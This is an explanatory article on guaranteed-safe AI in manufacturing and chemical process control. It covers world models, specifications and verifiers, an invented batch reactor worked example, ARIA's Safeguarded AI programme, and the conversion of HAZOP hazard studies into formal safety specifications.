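# Guaranteed-safe AI in manufacturing and industrial process control

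## What does a safety guarantee mean in a plant run by automatic control?

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system may act only after a program has proved its actions acceptable. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and an exact statement of which outcomes people will accept. In a factory or chemical plant, the actions are physical, such as opening a valve, raising a temperature target or sending the next batch to a particular vessel. A guarantee about them covers the physical behavior of the plant as well as the software, so its worth depends on how closely the model matches the equipment.

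### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the approach and defined its three parts. (David Dalrymple was then at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, a state funder with a programme on the idea.)

A world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the plant, including what is uncertain. Without one, a verifier can only check properties of the controller's own outputs, for example that it never commands a valve to open more than 60 per cent. Plant operators care about the effects of a command, such as the temperature an hour later, and a verifier needs a model to connect the command to those effects. Some uncertain events can be given probabilities, such as the failure of a pump that a company has run for years. Others, such as a contaminated delivery from a new supplier,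 have no credible probability, and economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A model can handle it by stating a range of possibilities and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Where feasible, the model should over-approximate, meaning that it should include at least everything the real plant might do. However, a range that is too wide can make a good controller impossible to prove safe.

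A safety specification is a precise statement of which plant behaviours are acceptable. For example, "the temperature stays below 180 °C at every moment of the batch" is precise enough, while "do not overheat" is too vague. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write precise specifications, but nobody has a good formal version of "this chatbot never gives harmful advice".

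A verifier is a program that checks whether the controller meets the specification in the world model. Ideally it also produces a certificate, such as a mathematical proof, that other people can check without trusting the program that found it. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of code can do it. People therefore need to understand the checker, but not necessarily the proof or the controller. The same test applies whether the controller is a neural network or a hand-written program.

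Under the definition, a guarantee can be a proof that nothing bad can ever happen, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or, more weakly, an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and look for strong guarantees only at level 8 or above. Ordinary testing is at level 5 or below, even when an automated tool searches for failures, because testing covers only the cases actually run.

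However strong the guarantee is, it is relative to the world model and the specification. A proof establishes that the specification holds if the plant behaves as modelled, but no amount of further proof can establish that the plant does behave that way. The paper gives a simple formula for how much model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, a controller that acts once a second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. If the chance of model error at each step is at most one in a million, a flawless proof supports about 97 per cent confidence that the property will hold for the whole shift. Determining ε is the hard part, because it can't be derived from the proof.

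The world may be too complicated for any model to be good enough. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other way of making AI safe also depends on assumptions about the world, only less openly. That seems right, but an openly stated assumption can still be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that includes guaranteed safety by design, similarly cautions that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

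Partly for this reason, the 2024 proposal supplements the proof with monitors that check the running system for signs that the model has gone wrong, and a trusted backup that then takes over and brings everything to a safe state. Switching off the main controller without a backup can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. It may also help to verify the system for only a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. Many hazardous plants already have roughly this kind of backup, separate from the ordinary layers of automation.

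### The layers of plant automation

The basic unit of automation is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or a motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures again, and the cycle repeats. Loops can also be nested, with the output of a slower loop becoming the set point of a faster one. Most of the layering in a plant comes from this nesting.

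The International Society of Automation's widely used ISA-95 standard numbers the layers from 0 to 4. Level 0 is the physical process. Level 1 consists of the sensors, valves and other devices that measure or act on it.

Level 2 holds the controllers. Many are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a control program and set actuators. *PLC-BinX* (2026), a paper on analysing PLC software, describes one such round as a scan cycle. A large site such as a refinery often has a distributed control system, in which a supervisory controller sends set points to many local controllers, some of them PLCs. Both kinds of system respond within fractions of a second. People still write most of this logic. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), the dominant arrangement is for engineers to program the PLC, which then runs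 a largely fixed task until they change it. This makes verification easier because the program being checked stays the same.

Some plants add model predictive control (MPC) on top of these basic loops, often years after the plant was built and usually for economic reasons. An MPC controller optimises a plan over a future horizon, subject to constraints, and applies only the first step, commonly as new set points for the basic loops. It then measures the process and plans again. Unlike a simple loop, an MPC controller already contains a model of the process and an explicit list of limits, though neither is necessarily good enough for a proof.

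Production scheduling belongs to level 3, where software decides which batch goes to which vessel and when, and also handles maintenance, quality checks and stock movements. *ISA-95*, a summary of the standard by the OPC Foundation, an industry body, gives this level time frames from days down to seconds, and gives level 4, business planning, time frames of months, weeks and days. Scheduling can affect safety because a schedule that starts two heat-producing batches at once can require more cooling than the site has.

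The safety instrumented system consists of sensors, logic and valves meant to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST describes it as often independent of the normal control system, so that a control failure does not disable the protection, although some modern products combine the two and let them communicate.

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the division of labour through two sets of limits. Normal control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits. Protection guards the safe operating limits, the bounds on temperature, pressure, level and similar quantities beyond which nobody may run the plant, and there has to be enough room between the two for the protection to act in time. The guidance also separates trips, which detect an excursion and shut something down, from interlocks, which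 block a dangerous action before anyone or anything can take it. (In practice, engineers often call both of them interlocks.)

Under the HSE guidance, a company may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for its normal control system, or about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. In a risk assessment, a failure of that system counts as a possible start of an accident, and the system does not count as protection. An AI controller would presumably be treated as part of the normal control system, and a proof about its software would not by itself change how these rules apply to it. HSE also notes that actuators are frequently the most unreliable part of a trip, and proving the logic correct does not make a valve less likely to stick.

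### Continuous, batch and discrete production

Plants also differ in how they produce goods. *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 Manufacturing Profile*, a draft NIST guide (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2025), divides manufacturing into process and discrete industries, though some sites do both. Process industries run either continuously, like a refinery or a distillation column, or in batches, like much food and biotech production, where a quantity of material goes through distinct steps with a clear start and end. Discrete industries perform a series of operations on separate items, such as machining parts or assembling electronics.

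Continuous processes, assembly lines and batch plants need different mathematics in the world model. Equations for flows, temperatures and concentrations describe a continuous process, which usually runs near a steady state. An assembly line is closer to a list of states, such as part present, clamp closed or drill running, and the permitted moves between them. A batch plant needs both kinds of description because its temperature changes smoothly while its valves and recipe steps switch. Mathematicians call this combination a hybrid system, and it is generally the hardest of the three to verify. A 2022 article published by AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, lists batch reactors among the typical uses of discrete control and criticizes university courses for leaving the subject out.

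### An invented reactor

A batch reactor makes a good test case for that reason. The one described here is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

An operator gradually feeds a reagent into a stirred tank, where it reacts and gives off heat. Coolant at 40 °C flows through a jacket, an outer shell around the tank, and the control system holds the batch at 80 °C. The jacket removes 10 kW for every kelvin of difference between batch and coolant, so it can remove 400 kW at this difference of 40 K. Feeding at the planned rate releases 350 kW, which leaves 50 kW in reserve. A dangerous decomposition starts at 180 °C. If the cooling failed while the full charge of reagent was in the tank and still unreacted, the reaction would heat the batch by 200 K, to 280 °C.

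These figures are enough for a small guarantee. Suppose the reagent reacts as fast as it arrives, so heat release never exceeds 350 kW. With the coolant fully on, the jacket removes 10 × (T − 40) kW at batch temperature T, which exceeds 350 kW whenever T is above 75 °C. A batch at 80 °C must therefore cool, and it cannot climb towards 180 °C while the coolant stays fully on. (In normal running the controller uses less than full cooling, or the batch would settle at 75 °C.) The heat balance is the world model, "T stays below 180 °C" is the specification, and the inequality is the certificate.

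The argument is valid, but its assumptions may not hold in the real reactor, for several reasons. Deposits on the jacket wall slow heat transfer, and once it drops below 8.75 kW per kelvin, the jacket can no longer remove 350 kW at 80 °C. The reagent may also fail to react on arrival, perhaps because the batch is too cold. It then accumulates, and the feed rate no longer limits the heat that the tank can release later. Half the charge, if unreacted, would be enough to heat an uncooled batch from 80 °C to 180 °C.

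HSE warns that a stirrer can lose its blades while the shaft keeps turning, and that this loss weakens the cooling and can set off a runaway reaction. It advises measuring the torque on the shaft instead of its speed. A world model that inferred stirring from shaft speed would wrongly indicate that the mixture was still being stirred when a runaway could start.

The specification can also be inadequate, even if every number in the model is right. It covers temperature but not pressure, so a controller could satisfy it while gas built up and burst the vessel. Plants normally look for such omissions in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team reviews how the process could deviate from its intended operation and why.

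A full guarantee for the reactor would have to combine a separate argument for each layer. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of compositional reasoning, in which each component has its own proof obligation. Combining the arguments takes care because the proof for one layer relies on assumptions that another layer has to satisfy. For example, a proof about MPC typically assumes that valves respond to commands. The table shows what each part might look like for the invented reactor.

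| Layer | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Measurement error, response time and ways of failing | Readings stay within a stated error; the feed valve closes within a stated time | Calibration and regular testing, which give statistics and not proofs |
| PLC or distributed control | The control program, its scan cycle and every possible sensor input | The feed valve never opens while the stirrer is stopped | A program that searches all states of the logic, or proves a property of them |
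| MPC | Equations for heat and unreacted reagent, with bounded disturbances | Temperature and unreacted reagent stay within limits | A proof that a safe plan now implies a safe plan at the next step |
| Production scheduling | Batch durations, vessels and cooling capacity | No vessel holds two batches; total cooling demand never exceeds supply | An independent check of the schedule against every constraint |
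| Safety instrumented system | Fastest credible temperature rise; failure rates of sensor, logic and valve | The reactor reaches a safe state before 180 °C, with a stated reliability | A worst-case timing calculation plus a reliability calculation |

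## Why have factories and chemical plants been proposed as early domains for guaranteed-safe AI?

Plants have been proposed as an early domain mainly because they already meet some of the requirements in the table, while most other places where people might want to use a capable AI system start with much less. A chemical company, for example, has equations for its reactors, sensors on its equipment, written operating limits and a separate system that can shut the plant down. ARIA, the British research funder, has tried to act on similar reasoning through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, although it has since prioritised cybersecurity.

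### The case for plants

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, sets out criteria for a good early application. Scientists should already understand the process, so that the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts rather than gaps in the science. Small differences in the starting state should not make predictions unreliable. Existing controllers should provide a baseline for comparison, and lack of reliability should be the reason AI is not already used. Ideally, the problem should also come in many sizes, from almost trivial to too large for current methods.

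Chemical plants do well on most of these. Energy and mass balances govern a reactor, and the first guarantee for the invented reactor took one line of arithmetic. The example also scales up easily. Two such reactors sharing a 600 kW cooling supply are a harder problem, because together they release 700 kW at the planned feed rate and somebody has to stagger them. Twenty reactors with shared steam and a maintenance schedule are much harder still. Researchers can test a method on the small versions before anyone relies on it for the large ones.

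It is less clear how predictable chemical processes are. Close to thermal runaway, when a reaction heats itself faster than the cooling can remove the heat, a difference of a degree or two can determine whether a batch cools or accelerates. However, a proof only needs to show that the controller keeps the batch in conditions well away from runaway, where its behaviour is much easier to predict.

The written limits give whoever drafts the safety specification numbers to start from, and the hazard studies that many companies already carry out record what could go wrong and why. The safe state makes verification more manageable, because the verifier can check whether the backup can still bring the plant to rest from its present state. For the invented reactor, the backup would stop the feed and open the coolant fully. Reagent already in the tank goes on reacting after the feed stops, so the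 proof also has to bound how much unreacted reagent the controller lets build up.

### The case against

Dalrymple acknowledged that people commonly consider such guarantees impossible or impracticable, and organised the programme around three doubts. The first is that nobody may be able to formally specify what safety means in the real world. The second is that an AI system trained to meet such a specification may be too expensive or too weak to compete. The third is that even a competitive system may go unused because companies buy ordinary AI instead. Plants raise a further doubt, because existing safeguards may leave little for a proof to add.

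Suppose, for illustration, that an incident in the invented reactor requires the safety instrumented system to act once every ten years, and that the system fails one time in a hundred. The reactor then has a dangerous event about once every 1,000 years. Suppose also that faulty control logic causes a tenth of the incidents, and that stuck valves, failed pumps and fouled jackets cause the rest. A perfect proof of the logic would lengthen the average time between dangerous events to about 1,100 years, and few companies would pay much for that improvement.

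One reply is that the proof is meant to let a company use a learned controller that it would otherwise refuse to install, and that might trigger the safety system far more often than today's logic does. The company would want such a controller because it could run the plant better. For example, raising the feed until the reaction releases 380 kW instead of 350 kW would increase the production rate during feeding by nearly 9 per cent. A proof that the controller could hold this narrower margin might be worth a lot of money, even if it never prevented an accident.

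But the margin allows for some loss of heat transfer in the jacket. At 350 kW and 80 °C, the jacket can lose 12.5 per cent of its heat transfer before it can no longer remove heat fast enough, while at 380 kW it can lose only 5 per cent. The company would therefore have to know the jacket's condition much more precisely at 380 kW. A controller that runs closer to the limit makes the guarantee more dependent on the model.

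Another obstacle is that each plant needs its own model, since even two reactors built from the same drawings soon differ in their deposits, valves and sensor errors. ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, a report by HASH, a start-up ARIA funded, provides some evidence of how much this matters. During 2025 HASH interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals at over 40 biopharmaceutical companies. It found that the most consistent barrier was access to usable data, particularly where different kinds of factory equipment stored their data only locally. Practitioners also kept much of the knowledge behind process control in their heads. HASH sells a platform for joining up company data, so it has some reason to stress such problems. Still, it responded by favouring pilots with clearer decision logic and less dependence on hardware, which is some evidence that the factory floor is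 not the easiest place to begin.

The most serious objection is probably that the worst hazards may be ones that no model includes. For example, a supplier might deliver the wrong reagent, or a contractor might close the wrong valve or leave a temporary hose connected. Engineers tend to design out the hazards they have thought of, so the remaining accidents come disproportionately from hazards they missed, which more proofs about the known hazards would not address.

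Defenders of the approach can reply that a monitor can detect a problem without recognising its cause. Dalrymple proposed checking incoming sensor data against the assumptions the proof relies on. In the invented reactor, a monitor could compare the heat the jacket removes with the heat the feed should release. A shortfall would suggest that reagent was accumulating, whether because the batch was too cold, the stirrer had lost its blades or the drum held the wrong chemical. I find this reply convincing for hazards that change something the plant measures. It fails for a contaminant that produces gas in a vessel without a pressure sensor, and for faults that develop faster than the backup can act.

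### ARIA's "gatekeeper" and the 2024 call

The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI controller operate only within agreed limits. Where ordinary testing covers only a finite set of inputs, the gatekeeper would establish a statement about a whole family *I* of possible conditions:

for every condition *C* in *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most *p*.

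For the reactor, *C* might be one combination of coolant temperature, jacket fouling and unreacted reagent at the start of a batch, and *I* might be the set of all combinations the engineers consider plausible.

AI models would first help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change. A training process that favours easily verified neural networks would then produce a controller. Another AI system would search for a proof of the statement above, and a small, separately verified program would check the proof.

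Dalrymple also had a strategic reason to care about commercial value. Dalrymple hoped that companies and governments might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, this agreement could hold if the safer route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. The programme therefore had to show that guaranteed-safe AI was both possible and useful.

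The thesis's first examples included electricity grids, telecommunications and clinical trials, but not industrial processes. Those appeared in August 2024 in ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which listed chemical process operations, water treatment and the tuning of bioreactors that make vaccines and drugs. ARIA wanted the funded teams to counter the view that guaranteed safety adds no economic value to what ordinary AI already offers.

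The call offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase, in which they would study what customers needed, find data, and write by hand a series of models and specifications, from simple to complex. Two to four teams would then share a little over £8 million to build something deployable, in the hope that an operator would be using it in practice by 2028. Only the second phase could have properly tested the economic claim.

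*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) lists nine teams and names manufacturing among the sectors the work might serve. An even split of the funding would have given each team £600,000, enough for a pilot study but not for a proved controller in a working plant. Oxford's own two projects dealt with business processes and the power grid.

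The project closest to a production line is a collaboration on biopharmaceutical manufacturing between the University of Birmingham and the drug company AstraZeneca. The university's public project entry, *Safeguarded AI TA3*, lists ARIA as the funder and the project as active from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027. The end date is 20 months later than the March 2026 limit in ARIA's call. The entry gives no reason for this and contains no aims or results.

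HASH has published more, including a use case that resembles the invented reactor. When a company moves a drug from the laboratory to full-scale production, its engineers adjust the recipe batch by batch to suit the larger equipment. HASH proposes an AI system that would learn from earlier transfers and recommend settings for the best run, the "golden batch". A safety layer would reject any recommendation that broke limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure or stirring speed, either directly or in simulation. HASH built a library of supply-chain processes, mathematical models of them and synthetic data, but ARIA's supply-chain report does not include a verified controller. Many people HASH interviewed did not want full automation in the near term and preferred to approve or change each recommendation.

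### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA changed its plans before the second phase began. It first dropped the machine learning part, for which it had offered a single £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. Many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the money into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

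Soon afterwards, ARIA cancelled the next stage of the industrial work, a planned second call for physical applications, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page. It let existing projects run to their scheduled end, with possible extensions for a few. ARIA gave the pace of AI progress as the reason. Its plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk models from open release, but this had not happened. ARIA concluded that defending software was more urgent.

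In its 2024 call, ARIA set verified software aside because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. By 2026 the agency had reversed that choice and was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, about four times the whole first-phase budget for physical applications. A rolling call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page covers only cybersecurity.

In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, still listed industrial process control, water operations and bioreactor tuning as possible uses, to follow as the tools mature. However, the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann left open whether there would be another call for applications that year.

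So far, ARIA has funded first-phase studies of physical applications and mathematical research, including more than 20 theory projects on its *Safeguarded AI* project list. It is building an open-source toolkit and has published plans and the HASH report. None of these documents describes a proved AI controller running in a factory or chemical plant. I wouldn't read the pivot as evidence that the idea fails in industry, since ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested it. But Dalrymple mentioned that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and slow feedback is a disadvantage of plants.

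### What cheap proofs change

Proof effort used to grow steeply with the size of the system, and specialists did most of the work by hand. AI systems can now do much of it, which removes one of the older objections to formal verification. But AI does not reduce every cost equally. Suppose a verified controller costs £1 million, with £700,000 for the proof and £300,000 for the model and specification. If AI makes the proof ten times cheaper, the total falls to £370,000, and the model and specification account for about 81 per cent of it. Ammann likewise argues that as proofs scale up, confidence comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit with care.

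Software gains more from this than plants do, because a program's code largely determines what the program does and so provides much of the model. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A reactor has no equivalent of code. Dalrymple's plan was for AI to extract model parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and sensor records, which should save a lot of labour. But a drawing can't show how much deposit has built up on the reactor's jacket wall, so somebody has to measure it.

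Proofs that are easy to run do make some of the modelling easier. An engineer can rerun the proof whenever the company replaces a pump, which weakens the objection that every plant needs its own model. The engineer can also vary an assumption until the proof fails. For the reactor, this gives the limit of 8.75 kW per kelvin on heat transfer, so the engineer learns what to measure and how accurately.

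They also make it easier to produce impressive proofs of the wrong thing. Suppose that in one part of a large model the jacket always removes at least 400 kW, while in another part the coolant stops during a power cut. These contradict each other, and any statement follows logically from a contradiction, including "the reactor is safe". A proof checker would accept the result because every step is valid. A consistency check can catch this mistake, but it can't detect omissions in a consistent model.

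Ammann wants tools that help people find such gaps by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For the reactor, a tool might generate a run in which the vessel bursts even though the batch stays within its temperature limit. This works only if the model includes pressure, and someone who knows the plant has to make sure it does.

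## How is a hazard study turned into a formal specification?

A plant's hazard studies already contain much of what a safety specification needs, but they are written in ordinary prose. An entry such as "high temperature trips the feed" is clear to the engineers who wrote it, but a formal specification must also state which temperature is measured, how high it must be to trigger the trip, how quickly the feed must stop and whether it may start again. The usual starting point is the HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI began to develop in 1963 and which is now covered by the international standard IEC 61882.

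### How a HAZOP works

*Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, describes the procedure. A team of process, instrument and safety engineers meets in sessions of at most two hours, under a leader who has no responsibility for the plant. The team divides the plant into nodes, such as a vessel or a length of pipe, and writes down each node's design intent, or what should happen there. It then combines a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and batch plants add words about timing, such as "early" and "late". Each combination that makes sense is a deviation. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences, lists the existing safeguards and assigns any remaining action to a named person.

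For the invented reactor, one node is the tank and its jacket during the feed. The design intent is that coolant holds the batch at 80 °C while the reagent reacts as fast as it arrives. Combining "no" with "coolant flow" gives this row:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Cooling lost while feeding |
| Causes | Pump failure, power cut, blocked line, valve closed by mistake |
| Consequences | Batch heats up; unreacted reagent goes on releasing heat; decomposition from 180 °C; vessel may burst |
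| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm and operator response; trip that closes the feed valve; pressure relief |
| Action | Instrument engineer to confirm trip settings and response time |

This is probably the most important row in the study. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 runaway accidents, lists cooling system failure as the most frequent cause of thermal runaway. But the only number in the row is the temperature at which the damage begins.

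### Limits, settings and reliability

Somebody therefore has to add numbers, and it is easy to add the wrong ones. An alarm setting is where an operator should step in, and a trip setting is where the protection system acts by itself. The safe operating limit lies beyond both. *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S.O.L*, from the consultancy exida, describes it as the point where troubleshooting stops and predetermined action takes over. The reactor might have an alarm at 85 °C and a trip at 90 °C, well below the decomposition temperature of 180 °C.

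In practice, people mix these numbers up. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, warns that badly designed tables leave readers unsure whether a figure is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm point. If someone writing a formal specification copies the trip setting and forbids any temperature above 90 °C, the verifier will reject a controller that lets the temperature reach 91 °C while the trip closes the valve, even though this is harmless. If they copy 180 °C instead, the verifier may accept a controller that doesn't leave the trip enough time to work.

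The row also doesn't specify how reliable the trip must be. Companies often decide this with a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often each cause occurs, multiplies that by the probability that every existing safeguard fails, and compares the result with a target frequency. If the result is too high, a safety instrumented system has to reduce it to the target, and the size of the reduction determines the system's safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system fails between one in 100 and one in 10 of the times it has to act. Each higher level is ten times stricter.

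*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through the example of a petrol tank that overflows and explodes. The target is at most one explosion in ten million years. One possible cause is that operators connect the wrong tank, which happens once in 200 fills, or once every four years at 50 fills a year. After allowing for ignition, calm weather and three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, Chambers calculates that this cause produces six explosions per million years. To meet the target, a further safeguard could fail at most once in 60 demands, which is SIL 1. However, five causes lead to the same explosion, and together they produce about 22 per million years, so the further safeguard may fail only once in about 220 demands, which is SIL 2. An analyst who considered each cause separately would have specified a system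 that was too weak.

If the reactor's trip has to act once every ten years and the company will accept one runaway in 5,000 years, the trip may fail once in 500 demands, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 2. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is not true of an alarm and a trip that share a thermometer. A SIL applies to sensors and valves as well as logic, so a specification needs it alongside the formulas that define what the trip must do.

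### From the row to formulas

The consequence column leads to a limit on the state of the reactor. Let *T* be the batch temperature in °C, and let *u* be the amount of unreacted reagent in the tank as a fraction of the full charge. If the cooling fails and the feed stops, the remaining reagent can heat the batch by up to 200*u* kelvin. The specification therefore requires

*T* + 200*u* ≤ 160.

The left-hand side is the temperature the batch would reach with no cooling, and the limit keeps it at least 20 K below the decomposition temperature. At 80 °C, *u* can be at most 0.4, so no more than 40 per cent of the charge may be in the tank unreacted. The formula treats the batch's heat capacity as constant, but a real tank holds less liquid early in the feed, so the same quantity of reagent would heat it more. No instrument measures *u* directly, so the controller has to estimate it, and proving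 that the limit holds requires the reactor's equations.

The safeguard column leads to a rule about timing: if the temperature exceeds 90 °C or the stirrer stops, the feed valve closes within 2 seconds. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. It adds operators such as G, "at every moment", and F with a time interval, "at some moment within this interval", to ordinary logic:

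G ( (*T* > 90 or stirrer stopped) → F[0, 2 s] feed valve closed ).

A program can calculate from a record of the signals whether the formula held and by how much. For the state limit, a batch at 80 °C with 30 per cent unreacted scores 140, which is 20 K inside the limit.

The timed formula is too weak, which is easy to miss in its English version. It would still hold if the valve reopened by itself as soon as the batch cooled back to 90 °C, or if the valve closed only for an instant every 2 seconds while the batch stayed hot. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without good reason, so the formula should require the valve to close within 2 seconds *and stay closed until an operator resets the trip*.

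The 2-second figure needs a justification too. Gould (2025), an engineer at the contractor Fluor, describes the usual one, a calculation showing that the protection can respond before the plant reaches failure conditions. If the feed takes four hours, 2 seconds of it adds one part in 7,200 of the charge, enough to raise the temperature by less than 0.03 K. The reactor could tolerate a much slower valve, so the figure is based more on what a good valve can do than on what the reaction requires. An engineer should know that before rejecting a valve that takes 3 seconds.

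The two requirements also interact. Suppose the cooling fails when the batch is at 80 °C with exactly 40 per cent unreacted. The trip acts only after the batch has warmed by 10 K, and fresh reagent keeps arriving until then. If it arrives as fast as the old reagent reacts, *T* + 200*u* climbs from 160 to 170 °C before the valve closes. That is still 10 K short of decomposition, so the margin was sufficient, but a verifier that applied the 160 °C limit at every moment would report a violation. Writing the requirements formally rather than in prose therefore forces the company to choose a remedy, such as adding a trip on low coolant flow, holding *u* to 35 per cent, or applying the limit only while the cooling works.

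### Why the reactor needs a low-temperature trip

Both requirements came from a row about too little cooling. Too much cooling is also dangerous, because it slows the reaction and lets the reagent accumulate. *Thermally Safe Operation of a Cooled Semi-Batch Reactor* (Steensma and Westerterp, 1988) made avoiding this accumulation the condition for safe operation.

In 1996 a reactor exploded at a British dye factory after a batch that should have stayed between 30 and 40 °C reached almost 50 °C. The operators stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C and started feeding again. About 30 per cent of the reagent probably built up unreacted, according to CCPS's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018), a safety bulletin from the American chemical engineers' institute. When the feed ended, the available cooling could not control the temperature, and the explosion threw the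 top of the reactor about 150 metres. Later studies suggested that the accumulation alone might not have been enough to cause the explosion, and that steam leaking into the jacket may have added heat.

The timed rule would not have helped in a case like this. If the invented reactor cooled to 60 °C while the feed continued, the stirrer would keep turning and the temperature would stay far below 90 °C. With 60 per cent of the charge unreacted, *T* + 200*u* would be 180, enough to start the decomposition. The reactor needs another trip, which closes the feed valve below 70 °C and keeps it closed until the batch is warm again. This also prevents an operator from starting the feed into a cold tank. Whether 70 °C is high enough depends on how fast the reagent reacts at that temperature, which the formula doesn't show.

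A HAZOP team would find this requirement under "less temperature", a different row. Formalising one row perfectly gives no protection against the others.

### Cause-and-effect matrices

Engineers already have a notation that lies between the worksheet and the formula. A cause-and-effect matrix lists conditions down the side and protective actions across the top, with marks where a condition should trigger an action. For the reactor it might look like this:

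| Cause | Close feed valve | Open coolant fully | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch above 90 °C | X | X | X |
| Stirrer stopped | X | X | X |
| Batch below 70 °C | X | | X |

The empty cell matters, because opening the coolant on a cold batch would make the accumulation last longer.

*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) treats such a matrix as a table of logical expressions that a verifier can use directly. The international safety standard for process plants recommends the notation. In the paper's case study, engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, verified the system that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator centre. Formalising the requirements made them less ambiguous, and comparing them with the program exposed discrepancies that the teams corrected.

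A matrix works well for rules that depend only on present conditions. Requirements that involve timing or memory, such as "within 2 seconds" or "until reset", don't fit into its cells, so engineers tend to put them in footnotes, which a faithful translation has to include.

A matrix and a program can also match because they contain the same error. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents help run a simulated chemical process, generates its cause-and-effect documents from the simulator's protective logic and automatically checks that the two match. This keeps the documents up to date, but a wrong trip setting would appear in both.

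### STPA, a control-based alternative

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that control a process, whereas a HAZOP examines the equipment piece by piece. According to *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024), STPA concentrates on unsafe interactions between components, while older methods such as fault trees concentrate on component failures. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls the process, look for contexts in which each command would be unsafe, and work out how those situations could arise.

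*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Each has an example in the reactor:

- Nobody commands the feed valve to close after the cooling fails.
- The controller opens the feed valve while the batch is cold.
- The controller opens the feed valve before the stirrer has started.
- The controller keeps the coolant fully open for too long, so that the batch becomes too cold.

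Reversing each statement gives a constraint on the controller, such as "never open the feed valve below 70 °C", which is close to a formula. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* uses such constraints as its safety properties. STPA is also good at finding accidents in which nothing breaks. For example, a scheduler might overload a shared cooling supply by starting two reactors at once, even though both controllers followed their instructions.

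HAZOP and STPA overlap. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies HAZOP guide words to sensor readings and control signals, and a team that did the same with the reactor's scheduler could find the cooling conflict. STPA is laborious, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) acknowledges, and it doesn't produce the trip settings or the failure frequencies that a LOPA needs. For a plant that already has a HAZOP, STPA seems most useful as an additional study of the commands that a new AI controller could give.

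### What language models can draft

Language models can make the drafting much faster. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They had experts judge the results because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison. At three minutes per row, a team would need ten hours, or five two-hour sessions, to check them all.

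*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the checking matters. The researchers gave four models the same plant diagram and instructions, and compared the output with an expert worksheet. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the accident scenarios were valid. The safeguards also heavily favoured procedures, such as telling an operator to check something, over equipment.

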